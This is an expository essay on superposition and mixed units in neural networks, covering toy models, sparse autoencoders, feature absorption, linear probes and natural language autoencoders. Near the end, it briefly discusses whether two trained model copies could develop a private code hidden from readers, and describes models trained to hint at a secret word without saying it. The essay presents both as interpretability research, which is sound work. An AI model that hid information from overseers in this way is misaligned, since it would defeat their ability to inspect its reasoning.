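W is a table of weights with one column per feature. The column is the feature's direction, meaning the pattern that the feature adds to the hidden units. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far the hidden pattern extends along each direction, and b is a list of biases. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Training minimises the loss

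L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which sets how much an error in that feature counts.

If two directions are not at right angles, a reading of one feature also picks up some of the other. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. For a version of the network without the ReLU, they give the loss as roughly

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as more features get a direction of full length, and the second rises as directions overlap. In this version, storing more features than there are units never reduces the total error. The ReLU changes this because, when only one feature is present, it sets any negative interference with the others to zero, so that interference adds no error.

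Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, with one unit and two features, a and b. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). If the unit stores a and ignores b, the average squared error is p. The unit could instead compute a − b, so that a positive activation stands for a and a negative one for b. This fails only when both features are on and cancel out, so the average squared error is 2p², which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, ignoring b gives an error of 0.05 and sharing the unit gives 0.005.

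### What training does as features become rarer

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on five features of different importance. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The changes between arrangements appear to be sudden and depend on a feature's importance as well as its sparsity.

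They then gave a layer of 30 units 400 equally important features. To see how the features shared the space, they calculated the fraction of a dimension that each one occupied:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. A feature with no overlap scores 1. Many features clustered at a few fractions, each of which matches a regular shape.

| Arrangement | Features in the group | Dimensions they share | Dimensions per feature |
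|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so superposition in networks of this kind is well established. The neat shapes may not appear in ordinary networks. Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes were probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model, in which all the features were equally common and independent.

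Features that always occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, while those that never did tended to get opposite directions. This may be why features that share a unit often seem unrelated. A cat's face and the front of a car rarely occupy the same part of a picture, so a network loses little by using one unit for both.

### Three features in two units

The triangle is small enough to work out by hand. Give three features, a, b and c, directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, with the direction for a along the axis of the first unit. The two activations are then

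unit 1 = a − ½b − ½c

unit 2 = 0.87(b − c)

where 0.87 is √3/2, rounded. To read a feature, multiply each activation by the matching part of that feature's direction and add up the results. For a this gives a − ½b − ½c, and the readings of b and c have the same form. Let each feature be 1 when present, and set the biases to zero.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings of a, b, c before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
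|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| b | −½ | 0.87 | −½, 1, −½ | 0, 1, 0 |
| a and b | ½ | 0.87 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| a, b and c | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Both units are mixed, since unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 has the same activation for b alone as for a and b together. But when only one feature is present, the readings recover it exactly. Recovering features from a weighted sum normally takes at least as many units as features, as the sum and difference units showed, but that rule applies when any combination of features can occur. If features are rare enough that they seldom occur together, two units are enough to recover three features.

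When two features are present at equal strength, each reading falls to half strength. A weaker feature can vanish. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, the reading of a is 0.8 and the reading of b is −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. When all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel, and the activations are the same as when no feature is present.

These two failures have different causes. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to represent amounts of red, green and blue. When no more than two colours are present, only one mixture fits any pair of activations. The half-strength readings are therefore a fault of the simple decoder, and a more elaborate one could recover both colours exactly. When all three colours can be present, different mixtures can produce the same activations. For example,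 a dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue produces the same activations as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can tell them apart.

For features that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove limits on how many can be on at once before this type of reading gets some of them wrong. The limit grows almost in proportion to the number of units if the directions are well spread out and the combinations of active features are random. If the reading must be correct for every possible combination, the limit grows only with the square root of the number of units, so four times as many units allow about twice as many active features.

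The triangle also complicates the Dreyfuses' contrast between context-free features and mixed activity. Each feature adds the same pattern to the two units whatever else is present, so r is zero in the notation of the coffee example. But the *reading* of a is 1, ½ or 0 depending on which other features are present. Someone who looked only at the readings could conclude that the network has no context-free features, when it has three whose readings are distorted when they occur together.

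### Why single units have a special status

In the toy model so far, it makes no sense to ask whether a unit has a meaning of its own. Replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, changes the mixture each hidden unit responds to but leaves the network's outputs exactly the same, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. The axes that correspond to the units are therefore not special. According to Elhage and colleagues, the same is true of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and of the main channel that carries information between the layers of a language model.

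Most hidden layers are different because they apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so rotating the activations first changes the result. For example, ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The function acts on one number at a time only along the unit axes, so a feature with its own unit can pass through or be blocked without affecting the other features.

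*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested whether the activation function causes activations to line up with single units. It used functions designed so that their favoured axes could point away from the units. The activations tended to line up with the favoured axes, whichever way those axes pointed. This helps explain why rotating AlexNet's units removed most of their matches with labelled features.

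Elhage and colleagues tested how this pull towards the units competes with superposition by training networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 hidden units. The hidden layer used a ReLU, which the task needs because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When every feature was present all the time, each unit responded to a single feature, so most features had no unit. When features were present 10 per cent of the time, a few units were slightly polysemantic. At 0.1 per cent, all of them were highly polysemantic.

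Many units fell in between, with one main feature that had a large weight and one or more others with smaller weights. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations come from its main feature, while the weaker ones come from a mixture. This would explain the "bible" units in Llama that were also active on unrelated passages, and it is another reason to distrust interpretations based on top examples.

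### Networks that must hold several words at once

Psychologists use "superposition" for something slightly different, the laying of several patterns over one another at the same moment. Suppose four units represent four words, with two units on for each:

| Word | Pattern |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| C | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| D | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

Each pattern is unambiguous by itself. But A and B together turn on all four units, and so do C and D, so when a network has to store two words at once, the active units don't show which pair it was given. Using one unit per word avoids this problem, which is called the "superposition catastrophe".

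In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, to hold several words at once over the same units. The network developed units that each stood for a single letter or word, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words. They suggest that the cortex also has to hold several things at once in short-term memory, which would help explain why some real neurons are so selective.

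Units in the absolute-value networks also became more selective when more things were present together, although the networks' task has nothing to do with memory. The Dreyfuses wrote about hidden units as though their readability depended on what a network has learned. These results suggest that it also depends on how much the network has to represent at one time. Bowers and colleagues studied small networks with a task chosen to create the problem, so their evidence shows that this pressure can produce selective units but not how often it does.

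### Superposition in full-sized networks

The simplest evidence is that some networks have more outputs than dimensions to compute them from. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 image classes from 512 dimensions, and that Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096. A space can't have more directions at right angles than it has dimensions, so some of the directions for these outputs must overlap. However, this applies only to the networks' final outputs. It doesn't show that a unit in the middle of a network responds to unrelated features for the same reason.

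Elhage and colleagues point to InceptionV1, where more units are polysemantic in later layers. This fits the toy model if complex features, such as floppy ears, are rarer than simple edges. AlexNet seems to show the opposite trend, since the share of units that people could describe was highest in the last convolutional layer. But that count relied on the image patches that activated each unit most strongly, which would hide its secondary features. For language models, the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers tended to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers included units dedicated to high-level features.

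In 2022, Elhage and colleagues also used the toy model to predict that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, because such models can have many more units if only a few have to be active at a time. Four years later, *The Expert Strikes Back* reported that units in these models are much less polysemantic.

Some of the evidence that single units respond to unrelated features is weaker than it looks. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30 per cent of units in GPT-2 that were most active for each class of text in a dataset. For IMDB, a collection of favourable and unfavourable film reviews, the two sets of units overlapped by more than 60 per cent. Two sets chosen at random would overlap by 30 per cent, and both kinds of review discuss films, actors and plots. The result shows that these units are not specific to one class, but it doesn't show that they respond to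 unrelated features or explain why they would.

Two studies suggest that overlap is not always harmful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a fairly small set of features with human ratings and found evidence that language models use overlapping directions to encode real relations between features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows how this could happen. When features tend to occur together, the overlap between their directions can strengthen the correct reading instead of adding noise. Small networks trained on such data develop clusters and circles of related features like those in real language models. This kind of overlap would produce units that respond to several related features, but it does less to explain units that respond to unrelated ones, such as lipstick and wild boars.

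There is also evidence that what activations represent depends on more than their direction. *Polytope Lens* reports that multiplying all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same number can change what later layers represent, even though the direction stays the same. Interference could be part of the reason. Suppose interference adds 0.15 to the reading for an absent feature, and a bias of −0.2 keeps that reading below zero. Doubling the activations raises the interference to 0.3 but leaves the bias unchanged, so the absent feature now reads as 0.1.

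### Mixed units without superposition

Even if a network has fewer features than units and the features' directions are all at right angles, every unit can still respond to several features, because the directions need not line up with the units. The sum and difference units were an example. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* treats this as the basic reason for polysemantic units, and adds that nonlinear functions only partly concentrate meaning in single units. The argument is mathematically sound, and one should expect mixing by default where no nonlinear function acts on the units. But the paper's examples from ResNet50 do not distinguish this cause from superposition. That would require finding the features and checking whether their directions all fit on a single set of axes at right angles.

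The random weights at the start of training can also put two features in the same unit. Suppose each of 100 features ends up in whichever of 1,000 units its initial weights happen to favour slightly. If these assignments are random, about five pairs of features will share a unit on average, and the chance that no two do is only about 0.6 per cent. Training may never move a feature to a free unit, even though there are plenty. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues in which a constant fraction of features share units even when units outnumber features.

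If starting conditions cause units to respond to unrelated features, changing those conditions should help. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer report a way of initialising and training toy networks that makes their units monosemantic, apparently without a loss of performance in at least some cases. This is good evidence that accidents of training matter in small networks. The theoretical result and the comment both concern simplified networks, so we can't use them to estimate how many units in a large language model are mixed by accident.

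Finally, a unit that looks mixed may be computing something about how features relate. The rain unit responded to both cloud and air pressure but represented only rain. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) suggests that a unit active for both "late" and "party" might represent "fashionable". Similarly, a unit that responded only to clock faces and combination locks might detect round dials with marks around the edge. The response to tall birds is harder to explain this way.

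Claflin looked for such relations in a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. Claflin first trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations by adding up a few elements from a large set, and then trained another network to predict what the autoencoder had missed. This reduced the error by 23.4 per cent, but only 4.5 per cent of that improvement came from terms that multiply elements together. The rest came from weighted sums of the elements. In a later version that trained everything at once, the multiplied terms alone gave 16.5 per cent of the total improvement on a measure based on the model's outputs. So there is some sign, in one layer of one model, of relations that a sum cannot capture, but weighted sums account for most of the gain. Even a genuine relation could have its own direction, which would make it another feature that might be in superposition.

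Superposition is an unlikely cause of mixed units for the features that Hinton named. Everybody in the two family trees has a nationality, a generation and a branch, so these features are never absent, and the six units that represent a person are more than enough to give each feature a separate direction. When an informal re-run produced two units that encoded both nationality and branch, the more likely causes were rotated axes or the random starting weights. Weight decay would not have prevented a rotation, because rotating the axes leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

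The 24 individual people, by contrast, share six units, and only one person appears in each question. If each person counts as a feature, the layer has four times as many features as units but never has to represent two at once, which is when superposition works best.

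## Can features spread over many units be recovered?

If a network stores its features as overlapping directions, researchers can't read the features until they find the directions, which are not known in advance. Since 2023, they have mostly searched with sparse autoencoders, which have recovered many directions that people can name and that affect the network's behaviour as expected from their names. But sparse autoencoders leave a good part of the network's activity unexplained, and the activity of one autoencoder latent can depend on which others are available, much as the Dreyfuses said of hidden units.

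Training networks to have readable units from the start would be simpler than recovering features afterwards. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity* by letting very few units be active at a time. Even when they allowed only one, which rules out superposition, they found polysemantic units.

Bricken and colleagues explain why training can produce a unit that responds to more than one feature, using the example of a single on-or-off unit that helps to predict the next word. Suppose every text has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature determines a different next word. If the unit comes on only for A, the network can predict the next word with certainty in a quarter of cases, but three words are equally likely in the rest. Its average loss is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit comes on for both A and B, two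 words are equally likely in every case, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed unit. Bricken and colleagues concluded that they should leave the network as it is and separate the features in its activations afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is x, the list of activations in one layer of the network under study as it processes one token. The encoder turns x into a much longer list of latents:

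fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

where fᵢ is the activation of latent i, eᵢ is the list of weights with which that latent reads the units, and b and cᵢ are biases. The ReLU is the only nonlinear step. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

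The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The network under study stays fixed, and the autoencoder never receives a list of features.

The three features stored in two units at 120 degrees show why the penalty is needed. When only feature a is present, the two activations are (1, 0). An autoencoder with a latent for each direction can rebuild them exactly with latent activations of 1, 0 and 0. Infinitely many other combinations also work, such as 2, 1 and 1, because the directions for b and c together cancel one unit of a. The latent activations sum to 1 in the first combination and 4 in the second, so the penalty favors the first, in which only the latent for a is correctly active.

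The penalty also pushes each active latent slightly below its correct value. If a single latent should be at 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's actual value. The minimum is at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.1 the latent settles at 0.95.

Researchers then label each latent, usually by having a language model describe the passages that activate it most strongly, as OpenAI did for single units. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEVerbalizer* that such a label describes the passages and may miss what the latent does inside the network. Testing what it does requires an intervention. Experimenters can ablate the latent by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the layer's activations and letting the network continue. They can also steer with it by adding a multiple of dᵢ, or fixing fᵢ at a high value, and looking at what the network writes.

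### From 512 units to 4,096 latents

Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 hidden units. One unit responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion sets of activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never fired in 100 million examples and another 292 fired less than once in a million, which left 3,636 to interpret.

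A member of the team, Adam Jermyn, then scored latents and units without knowing which were which. The team divided the activation range of each one into intervals, from barely active to the maximum. Jermyn judged whether the examples in an interval fitted one specific hypothesis and whether the effect on the next token made sense. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and units. The median unit scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median interval for a latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

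The difference is large, but it comes from one rater who had worked on the method. Latents also did better in automated tests. Claude, Anthropic's language model, described each latent and unit, then used the description to pick out the tokens that the latent or unit makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for units, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

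For a few latents, the team could apply the "only when" and "whenever" tests properly. One latent responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from the characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share is 25 per cent when the latent is barely active and 98 per cent when its activation is above 5, on a scale particular to this autoencoder.

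One explanation for the weak responses is that the latent's direction is slightly off. If it is off by 10 degrees, an unrelated feature can contribute up to sin 10°, or about 0.17, of its full strength to the latent's activation. Errors of this size would only matter when the latent should be silent or nearly so. Strong activations also affect the network's predictions more, so Bricken and colleagues considered them more important to get right. Still, knowing only that a latent is active is much weaker evidence that its feature is present than knowing that it is very active.

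The Arabic latent did less well on the "whenever" test. Its activity correlated with Arabic script at 0.74 over 40 million tokens. It missed several examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different latent fired in exactly those places. The correlations were 0.80 for a latent that responds to DNA sequences, 0.55 for one that responds to Hebrew, and 0.38 for one that responds to base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). Bricken and colleagues attributed the low figure for base64 mainly to a test rule that also accepted other kinds of code. They chose all four latents because they were easy to test, so the results are weak evidence about the average latent.

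The Arabic latent also passed the intervention test. Ablating it made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at its maximum after the numbers from 1 to 10 made the network produce a continuation that fitted the label. These effects are good evidence because the autoencoder had no access to anything that happens after the layer. No single unit matches the latent. The unit most correlated with it responds to many non-English languages, and 27 units have weights of at least 0.1 in its direction. Anyone examining the 512 units one at a time would have concluded that the network did not represent Arabic script.

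### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model can barely write a sentence. In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Their report, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describes autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

The best-known latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had learned from text alone. When the team held the latent's activation at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Other latents responded to flattery, discussions of deception and errors in computer code.

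The method therefore works on large models, but imperfectly. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest autoencoder never fired. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the layer's activity, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

### How many latents does one feature need?

Researchers choose the number of latents, and that choice changes what the latents represent. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64. With 4,096, they found three that together covered roughly the same text. One fired more on letters and another on digits. The third, which they couldn't explain at first, fired on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, they found many more for base64. Researchers call this feature splitting.

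The finer latents were not arbitrary. The program that divides text into tokens groups neighbouring digits together, so a single-digit token can't be followed by another digit. The latent for digits therefore makes further digits less likely. Nobody had specified this regularity in the autoencoder's training or thought to look for it.

Still, splitting makes it hard to say how many features the network has. In one of the larger autoencoders, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different setting, such as mathematical prose. A latent for "the" in mathematics depends on both a word and its context, so it is as mixed as the units the Dreyfuses complained about, although we can name what it mixes. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an autoencoder of unlimited size would find an ideal set of features, which smaller autoencoders summarise. If they are right, the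 general latents are approximations and the specific ones are closer to what the network uses, which is roughly the opposite of what someone looking for a few context-free elements would hope for.

### The latent that stays silent

A second, more serious problem is that a specific latent can absorb part of a general one. In *A is for Absorption*, David Chanin and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, represents the first letter of a word. They found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on many words beginning with S and on few others, but it did not fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead.

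The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let s be the pattern the network adds for any word starting with S, and w the extra pattern it adds for the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles. The table compares an autoencoder that keeps the two features apart with one that doesn't.

| Word | Network's activity | Separate latents: S, "short" | Penalty | Absorbing latents: S, "short" | Penalty |
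|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| sun | s | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| short | s + w | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the absorbing version, the direction of the second latent lies halfway between s and w, so it can reconstruct the whole pattern for "short" by itself. Both versions reconstruct all three words perfectly, but the absorbing one has a lower penalty, so training pushes the autoencoder toward it. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity does not fix the problem. The Arabic latent that does not activate on "al-" looks like an earlier case of it, although Bricken and colleagues did not test for this.

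Dreyfus's premise applies here to latents instead of hidden units. The absorbing latent for S computes s − w, so its activity depends on a feature its label doesn't mention, and when it is inactive the word may still start with S. It passes the "only when" test but fails the "whenever" test. Because it fails only on particular words, a rater who inspects typical examples will probably miss the failures.

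But the fault in this example lies with the autoencoder. The network adds the same pattern s to "sun" and to "short", so in the notation of the coffee example r is zero and the feature is context-free. Measuring the activity along s itself would give 1 for both words. Chanin and colleagues could detect absorption in Gemma because an ordinary linear probe, a direction fitted to labelled examples, picked out first letters more reliably than the latents did. A latent's dependence on context therefore doesn't show whether the network's own feature depends on context, and for most latents there is no probe to compare with.

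### What the reconstruction leaves out

Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder with 4,096 latents recovered 79 per cent of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. They calculated this by comparing the loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the layer with the loss when zeros replace it. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5 per cent.

These percentages make the method look better than it is, because setting a whole layer to zero is a very low standard. If doing so raises a model's loss from 2 to 7, recovering 94.5 per cent of the difference still leaves the loss at about 2.28, and for a good language model an increase of 0.28 is a serious loss of ability. In a forum comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than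 a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Leo Gao of OpenAI basically agreed, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind warned that converting loss into computation is hard to do properly. Gao's team had already reported that GPT-4 with a 16-million-latent autoencoder inserted had the same loss as a model trained with about 10 per cent of the computation.

The part of the activations that autoencoders miss seems to have structure, so it matters more than random noise would. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations, and that larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly as smaller ones did. Adding latents may therefore not be enough to recover what is missing.

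Some features may not be single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, also from 2024, Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with neighbouring days about 51 degrees apart. If Monday is at 0 degrees, a reading along Monday's direction gives cos 51°, or about 0.62, for both Tuesday and Sunday, so putting the days in order takes two directions. When the researchers moved a model's activity around the circle, its answers changed accordingly on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

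They found one of these circles by looking for groups of latents with related directions. An autoencoder can represent the week with one latent for each day, and each latent would have an accurate name. But the names would leave out the order of the days, which lies in the angles between the latents' directions. A complete list of readable latents can therefore miss the part of a representation that the network uses to compute.

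### Readable latents in a scrambled network

Bricken and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder would find readable latents in a network that had learned nothing. They randomly shuffled the weights of their trained model and trained a new autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents each responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". The researchers could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training had created structure beyond what is in the text.

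Thomas Heap and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (January 2025). They used automated descriptions and scores to compare autoencoders for trained language models with autoencoders for the same models with random weights, and the scores were similar.

The two results are compatible. A network with random weights still gives each token its own pattern of activity, and an autoencoder can pick that pattern out. The description "fires on the word *file*" is then correct and earns a high score, even though it reflects only the input text. A good automated score therefore shows that a latent is readable, but not that the network learned the feature. Showing that requires evidence of effects on the output, which Bricken and colleagues relied on.

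In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated from the weights alone which tokens each latent makes more likely in two Gemma-2 models. They counted a latent as semantic if its top tokens were spelled alike, had similar meanings within the model, and stood out from the rest. About a quarter of the latents passed all three tests. The exact share means little, because Liu and Deng set each cutoff so that half the latents in one chosen layer would pass it. At that layer, 12.5 per cent would pass all three tests if the tests were independent, and 50 per cent if they were identical.

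Liu and Deng's ablations are more informative. Removing a semantic latent usually changed the score of its top token far more than removing a non-semantic latent of the same strength. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents, depending on the model and layer, and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. The non-semantic latents may still have meanings, since one that responds to legal prose might slightly change the scores of thousands of words. Liu and Deng suggest that many of them affect the model's internal processing, for example by directing which earlier tokens the next layer draws on. If so, it may be a mistake to ask what every latent stands for, and the same could be true of hidden units.

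### Probes, prompts and the autoencoder

If autoencoders recover the features a network uses, their latents should be good at detecting those features and steering with them. In 2025, several groups compared the latents with much simpler methods.

The most direct comparison was AxBench, in which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested hundreds of concepts on two Gemma-2 models. One of the simple methods, difference in means, takes the average activity on text that contains a concept and subtracts the average on text that doesn't, which gives a direction for that concept.

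The detection score was the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above one without it. Difference in means scored about 0.94 and the latents about 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model judged whether the output showed the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently, and combined these judgments into a score from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89, difference in means 0.24 and the latents 0.17.

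Part of the gap comes from bad labels. AxBench took each concept from the published description of a latent and then used that latent, even if the description was poor. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best latent, detection rose above 0.9, but steering did not improve. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues argued that the latents that best detect a concept often don't produce it. Choosing latents by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as good, which brought it close to methods that learn from labelled examples.

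Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection in harder conditions, where a plain probe might do poorly. Their 113 datasets included versions with few examples, groups of very unequal size, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Latents did better on some datasets, but no combination of methods that included latents consistently beat the best combination without them.

These results count against autoencoders, but I don't think they support the Dreyfuses. A linear probe is a fixed direction across many units, and probes did very well. If a probe can pick out a concept from labelled examples, the layer's activity carries that concept in a simple form, however mixed its units are. But someone has to choose which concepts a probe looks for. Defenders of autoencoders reply that their method is meant to find those concepts, and that a comparison using concepts somebody has already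 named doesn't test this. They have in mind findings like the base64 latent for encoded text.

### Newer designs

Several later designs keep the basic idea but change how they enforce sparsity. Gao's team at OpenAI dropped the sparsity penalty and kept only a fixed number of the most active latents for each token. This prevents activations from being underestimated, but it does not prevent absorption, because representing "short" with one latent instead of two still leaves room for another latent to be active.

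Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, deal with absorption more directly. They are trained to rebuild the activity from the first few latents alone, then from a larger group, and so on. In the example above, suppose the latent for S belongs to the first group and the one for "short" does not. When the first group rebuilds s + w alone, the squared error is 2 if the latent for S does not fire and 1 if it does, so training pushes the latent for S to fire on "short". Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption, though the autoencoders rebuilt the activity somewhat less accurately. Google used this kind of training for Gemma Scope 2, the collection of autoencoders that Meng and colleagues worked with.

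*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, describes another design, the transcoder. It learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of copying the layer's activity, which makes it better suited to tracing a computation.

### Turning activity into sentences

The newest methods give up the list of latents and have a language model describe the activity directly. *SAEVerbalizer* goes partway, using a language model to describe individual latents. Meng and colleagues inserted a latent's direction into the middle of the model and trained the later layers to produce the latent's description without example passages. With their largest model, the results agreed with existing descriptions for about half of the latents not used in training, and for 80 per cent of a smaller set from the start of the list. Agreement is only a rough measure,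 since the existing descriptions were based on top examples and share their weaknesses.

According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an activation oracle is a slightly retrained copy of the model under study that answers questions about any activity placed in its prompt. To train one, researchers need examples for which they already know the right answer.

Natural language autoencoders avoid that requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together:

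1. The verbaliser receives h, the activity at one token, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor receives only the paragraphs and produces ĥ, an estimate of the original activity.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for text from which the reconstructor gets close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer.

It is the same design as before, with English in place of the latents. The measure of success is the share of the variation that survives:

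1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activity. The two copies first practise on summaries of the preceding text, which gets them to between 0.3 and 0.4. After full training they reach 0.6 to 0.8.

In one case, the descriptions helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

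### Is the text true?

This training does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could, for example, have developed a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them on. The reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, which strongly suggests that the information lay in the ordinary meaning of the text. The descriptions also agreed well with the latents of sparse autoencoders.

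But they contain many false statements. For a text on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentions. The error rate stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true statement also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. These findings all concern statements that can be checked against the text. The error rate could be higher or lower for statements about what a model believes or intends, which can't be checked that way.

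Interventions also help here. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyme about a carrot, a description generated from its activity mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of rhyming with "rabbit", although the steering worked only about half the time.

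A common objection is that the verbaliser might just work out the surrounding text and rephrase it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) answers this with models that had each learned to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. Three of them received the same text, and the verbaliser gave three different answers, so the difference must have come from the activity. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activity from the altered model's and verbalised the remainder, which recovered the secret word in most cases. This is close to Pylyshyn's 1984 suggestion about the cup with and without coffee, with a language model added to name what is left.

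*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the information a model can give about a text with the information in its activity. One test used English essays by people with nine different native languages. Qwen3-8B, an open model, usually did better on such tests when given descriptions of its own activity on a few tokens than when given the text.

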